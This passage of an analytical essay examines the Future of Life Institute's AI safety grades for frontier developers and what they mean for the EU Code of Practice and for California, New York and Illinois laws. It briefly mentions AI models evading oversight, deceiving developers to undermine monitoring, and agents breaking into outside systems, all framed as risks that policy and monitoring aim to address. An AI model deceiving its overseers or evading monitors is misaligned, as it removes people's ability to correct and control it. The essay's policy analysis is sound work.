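| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
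| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The current harms domain covers how models do on safety benchmarks and how companies handle privacy, serious incidents and military use. Governance covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.

Existential safety has by far the narrowest range of scores on FLI's grade-point scale. The last column below shows how much each domain contributes to the overall gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

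| | Lowest to highest grade, in points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 0 to 3.0 | 21% |
| Current harms | 0 to 2.7 | 18% |
| Safety frameworks | 0 to 2.7 | 18% |
| Information sharing | 0.7 to 3.3 | 18% |
| Risk assessment | 0 to 2.3 | 16% |
| Existential safety | 0 to 1.3 | 9% |

Anthropic's six letter grades average 2.55 points and Mistral's average 0.12, a gap of 2.43. Existential safety adds 1.3 points to Anthropic's total and nothing to Mistral's, which accounts for about 0.22 points of the gap (1.3 divided by six), or 9%. The published scores differ slightly, with a gap of 2.33, because FLI averages the reviewers' marks before turning them into letters.

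The overall ranking therefore mostly reflects things other than plans for superhuman AI. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between December 2025 and July 2026, according to Axios, but got an F on existential safety both times. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the top three developers already had a C+ or a C overall but Ds on existential safety. SaferAI's scores also varied more overall, from 8% to 34%, than on risk tolerance, where they ranged from 3% to 22%.

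Scores within the governance domain follow a similar pattern. FLI's staff scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company averaged more than 1.0. But on the items about checking that the system works, such as tracking how often reporters suffer retaliation, Meta got a 2 and the other eight companies got 0.

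### How much of the gap is disclosure

The five companies that answered FLI's survey hold the top five places overall. Kulp reported that Meta was the only American company that did not answer for the December edition. Meta came sixth in that edition, then answered in 2026 and rose to fourth. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and fell three places.

Answering the survey can raise a grade directly. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so its whistleblowing score of 5.6 depends on details it gave in the survey. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and it scored zero on them because FLI's staff give no points where they find no information.

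The survey can't explain the whole change in ranking. Meta also published a much fuller safety framework in April 2026, and reviewers criticised xAI for the mass generation of child sexual abuse material with its Grok model. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. Still, some of the difference between a C and an F comes from how much a company discloses, so the gap in actual practice is uncertain.

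### What averaging does to the overall grade

Because the six domains count equally, a developer with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33 points, which is a B+. It would still get a B+ with an A+ in all five. A company with no credible strategy for controlling superhuman AI could therefore score near the top of the scale.

A much better strategy would also make little difference to the overall grade. If Anthropic raised its existential safety grade from a D+ to an A, which no developer has come close to, its overall grade would rise from a C+ to a B.

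FLI could instead make each company's overall grade its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. These are the companies' existential safety grades, because none of them did worse in any other domain.

This rule makes sense if the domains protect against different failures. A car with good tyres, lights and seat belts but no working brakes would fail inspection, even though it passed three of four checks. Similarly, a strong whistleblowing policy might help expose a danger, but it can't replace a method for keeping control of a superhuman system.

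But the rule would also hide most of what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) found. Meta, which has a published framework and tests for loss of control, would get the same overall grade as Mistral, which has neither. Mistral could publish a good framework without raising its grade. An average better suits FLI's aim of pressuring companies, because it rewards improvement in any domain. It works as a measure of general effort, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of readiness for superhuman AI.

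Averaging can also hide a serious problem within a domain. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Anthropic still got the highest grade for current harms, a domain where military use is only one of nine indicators and reviewers could choose whether to give it more weight.

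### What separates a D+ from an F

According to FLI, research records and support for outside researchers, rather than an explicit strategy, lifted three companies above an F on existential safety. Its yearly counts of technical safety papers, which end in May 2026, are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
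| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three published 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%. The count covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, such as interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. It excludes model cards and papers on making models more capable or on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

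The count treats minor and major papers alike and doesn't show whether a company applies the results to its own models. It omits research that companies keep private. It also doesn't measure safety research relative to capabilities work, so a company that doubled its safety research while increasing its capabilities work tenfold would appear to have improved.

Published research also helps other developers. If Anthropic publishes a better way to detect a deceptive model, Mistral can use it too. The count is therefore a better measure of how much a company contributes to the field than of how safe its own models are.

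Support for outside researchers has the same limitation. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship that gives researchers funding and mentors, and FLI lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. FLI found no formal mentoring or grant programme for safety research at Meta, though the company gave outside evaluators early access to its Muse Spark model. DeepSeek publishes snapshots of its models from partway through training, an unusual resource for researchers, but it still got an F.

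These activities cost money, which may favour the largest companies. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Krishan it was an interesting question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest", but he declined to speculate. Wealth and location can't be the whole explanation. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and xAI was worth about $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Both are American, but Meta has nine papers and xAI has none, so the companies' own priorities must matter too.

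The difference between a D+ and an F is therefore real, but it is weak evidence of whether a company could control a superhuman system. If xAI hired a large safety team, published 30 good papers and funded outside researchers, it would probably rise to a D or D+. Like OpenAI, it would then have useful research but no explicit strategy.

### Better practice and present risk

The differences between developers matter most for harm that AI can already do. The current harms grades depend partly on what models and companies have done, so they are better evidence about such harm than grades for written plans. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager has good reason to care that reviewers gave xAI an F after people used Grok to create fake nude images of real people, including minors.

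Good testing can also prevent much larger harms. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Because Anthropic had tested for this, it knew to restrict access. A developer that did little testing might release a model with the same abilities and learn about them only after people had been harmed. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for risk assessment, so this is a serious worry if their models catch up.

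However, the leaders' practices also have large gaps. FLI found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These trials compare what people can do with and without a model's help, so they are among the most direct tests of whether a model would help an attacker. OpenAI also said that outsiders finished testing only after the company had used the model widely internally. Outside testing at that stage can still protect the public, but it comes too late to prevent a model from causing harm inside the company.

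Higher grades don't guarantee good results either. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a C for current harms despite lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' deaths. Reviewers thought passing the safety benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality", and FLI agrees that the benchmarks probably understate the harm. Better practice probably lowers present risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

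### Safety as advertising

One of FLI's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies keep "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A company could truthfully advertise that it came first in FLI's index without mentioning its D+. Journalists can also create this impression. Krishan's article opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, although it later lists the index's criticisms.

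This became a public dispute in November 2026. The day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety led a statement attacking the company's reputation for safety. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's branding with what it calls a "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, including Nobel laureates.

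The statement and the index are compatible. FLI uses the Center's benchmarks as evidence in the current harms domain, where Anthropic got the highest grade. Anthropic's models can behave better than its competitors' while its plans for more powerful models remain inadequate. The signatories have a strong case against calling Anthropic "safe" but a weaker one against calling it "safer", a description the index broadly supports.

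Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He wants companies to concentrate on containing and monitoring AI agents. He has a point, because recent incidents in which agents broke into outside systems showed that the companies that warn most about losing control had not reliably contained their own agents.

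But Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument, and Mistral hasn't shown that it does better. FLI found no public plan at Mistral for monitoring models during internal use, which is similar to the work he recommends.

Whether the differences between developers are marginal depends on the risk. On existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI are only about a third of the way from an F to an A, which is too little to justify advertising that they are ready for superhuman AI. On sexual abuse imagery or help with cyberattacks, the differences are large enough that a company could reasonably tell its customers about them.

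### The danger of being ahead

The danger from a developer also depends on how capable its models are, and a difference in capability can outweigh a difference in precautions. In an invented example, suppose a leading developer's model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent half of these catastrophes, leaving a risk of 1 in 2,000. A developer far behind has no safeguards, but its model is so much weaker that the risk is only 1 in 100,000. The leader is 50 times as dangerous despite being more careful, and it would need safeguards that prevent 99% of catastrophes to match the other developer's risk.

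If the weaker developer later builds an equally capable model and still has no safeguards, its risk rises to 1 in 1,000, twice the leader's. So an F is a warning about what could happen if that company catches up. DeepSeek, then outside the top ten, released a new model, V4, soon after FLI chose the companies for the July index.

FLI's staff raised a similar concern about Anthropic, the company at the top of their index. They wrote in their evidence to the panel that it had arguably become "the leading driver of the superintelligence race", because it had the strongest model at the time and emphasised AI that improves itself. A leader can also increase the risk from other companies if they respond by moving faster. But it may discover dangers first and publish defences that competitors can use. We don't know which effect is larger, so we can't tell from the grades whether the world is safer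 with Anthropic in the lead.

Reviewers may already have graded the leading companies more strictly because of their greater ambitions, but a single letter can't show whether a company has weak plans for a very dangerous system or no plans for a much less dangerous one. FLI could make this clearer by printing dangerous capability test results beside each existential safety grade. Outsiders would have to run many of those tests, because the companies with the lowest grades publish few results.

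## What the shared verdict implies for law and policy

The grades assess how well prepared developers are. Panelists, campaigners and companies have drawn very different conclusions from them about what governments should do, and each conclusion depends on at least one premise that the grades can't establish.

### The conclusions and their premises

The Future of Life Institute's panel concludes that self-governance isn't enough. The institute's July 2026 report calls for external verification and "a floor of practice", meaning minimum standards that hold even under competitive pressure. The grades partly support this, since no developer has risen above a D+ in four editions. But the panel must also assume that outsiders with legal powers would do better, which depends on their skill, access and willingness to penalise large companies. The panel partly concedes this by warning that new laws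 will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously.

Verification and minimum standards solve different problems. An auditor can confirm that a bank holds the $1 billion in reserves it reported, but the bank may need $5 billion to survive a crisis. Only a minimum reserve requirement addresses that shortfall. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its safety framework even if the framework sets no limit on risk. Developers got their lowest marks mostly for things they hadn't written, so minimum standards matter more here than verification.

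The panel also wants companies to treat the promise to pause as a "genuine and unilateral red line". This fits poorly with its main conclusion, because companies would face the same competitive pressure to break a restored promise unless a law made them keep it. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, is more consistent. He wants binding standards for everyone because, as he told Krishan, people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race".

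Supporters of a ban conclude that the development of superintelligence should stop until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and FLI's Superintelligence Statement takes this position. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

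The lack of a credible plan justifies a ban only if superintelligence could arrive before developers have such a plan, the danger outweighs what people would lose by waiting, and developers in other countries wouldn't build it instead. The last condition is the hardest to defend if only one country passes the ban, since FLI gave failing grades for existential safety to companies on three continents.

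A ban also needs a workable definition of what it prohibits. If it covered only superintelligence, a company might not know that it had broken the law until it had trained the system. A ban on precursors would apply earlier but could also cover existing products, and Reason objected in a headline that the bill would criminalise today's AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That proposal might attract wider support, since even Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that superintelligence is close, considers a fully closed research loop a better target for regulation.

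Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI argue more modestly that developers could improve substantially by adopting their peers' best practices. They point out that once one company has committed to a measure, its competitors can't easily call it impractical. This argument assumes that the best existing practices are good enough to copy. That is plausible for governance, but copying would have raised the top score for risk tolerance by only about one point. The researchers also acknowledge that improvement may depend on competition and regulatory pressure, so developers may not take the advice unless a law requires it.

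People who oppose new rules can reply that an advocacy group's grades prove little, roughly as Mistral did when it objected to FLI's method. Others have spent heavily against regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a super PAC, a fund that can spend without limit on American elections. It launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation, with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Brockman and Sam Altman have since called for limits on superintelligence.

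Some of the low marks don't depend on the raters' opinions, such as the zeros for frameworks that give no probability of harm, so critics can't dismiss them all as advocacy. A better argument against new rules would accept the grades and hold that the rules would do more harm than they prevent, for example by slowing useful research or by favouring companies that can afford large legal departments. The grades can't show whether the rules would do so.

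### What existing laws require

The Future of Life Institute notes that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address strategy for existential risk. The table shows how far four sets of rules address this strategy and risk tolerance.

| | Dates | Must the developer state a risk tolerance? | Must it plan for superhuman AI? | Must it stop if the risk is too high? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Yes, but it chooses the level and can use words | Only for the next levels of capability | Yes, by its own criteria |
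| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | No | Only if its own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | No | Only if its own framework says so |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | No | No | Only if its own framework says so |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Following the Code of Practice is one way to meet them, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that doing so isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission can enforce the duties by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it.

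The most relevant part of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes close to requiring a risk tolerance. A developer that signs must describe and justify how it will decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It normally does this by defining levels of model capability, called tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the tiers must be measurable. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then adds a safety margin to allow, for example, for abilities its tests may have missed.

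If the developer judges a risk unacceptable, it must also stop developing, selling and using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. Unlike developers' own promises to pause, this rule has no exception for when a competitor is careless. However, the Code waives its security requirements for a model less capable than one anyone can download.

Under the Code, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it can express those estimates in words such as "moderate". Suppose a developer sets a risk tier at a score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, rates a biological attack as unlikely but severe, and argues that its safeguards make this risk acceptable. It could satisfy the Code without giving outsiders a way to calculate the expected harm. It would still be more precise about dangerous abilities than most of the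 frameworks that SaferAI's researchers scored.

The Code requires some planning for more capable AI. Signatories must assess risks including loss of control. They must outline the safeguards they would need at each tier and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier already reached. When they review their frameworks, they must consider how they expect to develop and use models over the next 12 months. A review by Anthropic in late 2026 should therefore cover the automated research that the company thinks possible in 2027. But the Code doesn't require signatories to explain how they would keep control of systems far beyond human ability, which FLI's strategy indicator does require.

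Raters might not learn what a developer has written under the Code. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks but publish only summaries, and only when necessary. A company could therefore get an F from FLI for having no public plan even if it had given the AI Office a reasonable one.

The Office would then have to judge that plan itself. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They worried that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments and work out what they meant for the Office.

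### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), having earlier vetoed a broader bill. SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* reproduces the central section of the law. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company uses it internally. But the developer sets its own thresholds, and the ten matters don't include how much risk it accepts or a plan for superhuman AI. If it makes a material change to the framework, such as dropping a commitment, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

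California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would therefore take a legal risk by advertising a plan for controlling superintelligence that it didn't have, but not by saying nothing about the subject.

A developer can also spread its promises across several documents. According to FLI, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the two cover different risks. The compliance document has two qualitative tiers for sabotage and loss of control. If only that document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating that law's duty to follow its framework.

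The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's ten matters almost exactly, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The New York law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the causes it lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user. This definition gives every developer the same measure of severity, but a risk tolerance also needs a maximum probability, which the law doesn't set. The law also doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that poses such a risk.

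The definition also weakens one argument from marginal risk. It excludes dangerous information that people can already find in a similar form, unless they can find it only in other general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't leave a danger out of its assessment just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same instructions.

New York will also get some warning of loss of control, because developers must report certain incidents within 72 hours. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine monitoring and thereby raises the risk of catastrophe. A report could prompt action before a worse incident, but developers would still need a plan.

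New York's requirements may become stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that the law requires annual independent audits, unlike the California and New York laws. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties both start on 1 January 2028. The topics a framework must cover, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, resemble California's and include neither a risk tolerance nor a plan for superhuman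 AI.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law's framework requirements. According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials. An auditor could therefore find out whether a company is ignoring its own thresholds, which SaferAI's researchers can't tell from a published framework. But a company wouldn't fail the audit for having no risk tolerance, because the law doesn't require one.

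MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that delaying the audit requirement until 2028 gives people time to develop auditing expertise. The delay could also cause problems, because the requirement takes effect only months before OpenAI's March 2028 target date for its automated researcher.

Auditing may spread beyond Illinois. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

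### Failures that switching supplier can't fix

When one company performs badly, its customers can often solve the problem by switching to a competitor. A business worried about Grok producing abusive images can choose a model from a developer with better safeguards, and if enough customers do the same, xAI has a reason to improve.

This doesn't work for existential safety. A customer who leaves Meta for Anthropic moves from a developer with an F to one with a D+, which still means a weak strategy. Many of the people in danger have also never bought anything from either company.

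If developers know what to do but can't afford to do it alone, a rule that applies to all of them can help. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs each developer $100 million a year. A developer that adopts it alone also loses $400 million in sales, because its models come out later than its competitors'. If each developer will spend at most $200 million on safety, none will adopt the safeguard alone, because doing so would cost $500 million. If a law requires all of them to adopt it, none loses sales to a competitor, and each pays only $100 million.

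The rule has to cover the competitors that matter, though. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in those states. But New York's framework duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only to models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. A Chinese company that used a powerful model only inside China would not be covered. The rule might then put American developers at a disadvantage without removing the danger.

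If nobody has a suitable method, shared research is likely to help more than a rule. A reliable way to estimate how often a model could evade its monitors would benefit every developer, including those that paid nothing for it. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the work, and governments or joint funds can fund some of the missing research. The EU Code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and lets them use joint forecasts to estimate how soon their models will reach new capability levels. Stelling and colleagues suggest that gaps common to all developers can also help researchers decide what to work on.

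All developers share some gaps that each could easily close alone. For example, none has promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Public criticism and low grades might be enough to get them to make that promise.

### Requiring methods that nobody has

The strongest objection to a strict law is that it can't make developers use a method that doesn't exist. Suppose a law required every developer to prove that its yearly chance of losing control of a model was below 1 in 10,000. No developer could honestly do so today. Regulators would have to stop frontier development, leave the law unenforced, or accept numbers with little evidence behind them. The last option might be the worst, because people could mistake the numbers for proof of safety.

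Supporters of a ban would welcome a halt because they think a company shouldn't build a system it can't show will be safe, much as a drug company can't sell a new drug before testing it. Their opponents can point out that current models are useful and that METR judged the present risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. More precise grades wouldn't resolve this dispute, because the two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a system is safe.

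Lawmakers can require developers to explain their forecasts without requiring proof. The EU Code accepts estimates in words rather than numbers, but developers must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. It also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the standard can rise as methods improve. METR (2025) interprets this as a duty to meet and exceed best practices. If the AI Office agrees, SaferAI's advice to copy other developers' best practices could gradually become compulsory for those that sign the Code.

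American states could also ask for more without waiting for new science. They already define which harms count as catastrophic. A state could require each large developer to publish the highest yearly probability of such harm it would accept, given as a range, and to explain how it chose that range. The developer would also have to name the test results that would make it stop. Auditors could then check whether it stopped when it got those results.

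Developers would be tempted to state a limit so loose that they could hardly break it. But a company that admitted accepting a 1 in 100 chance each year of helping to kill more than 50 people would have to defend that figure to its customers, insurers and the legislature.
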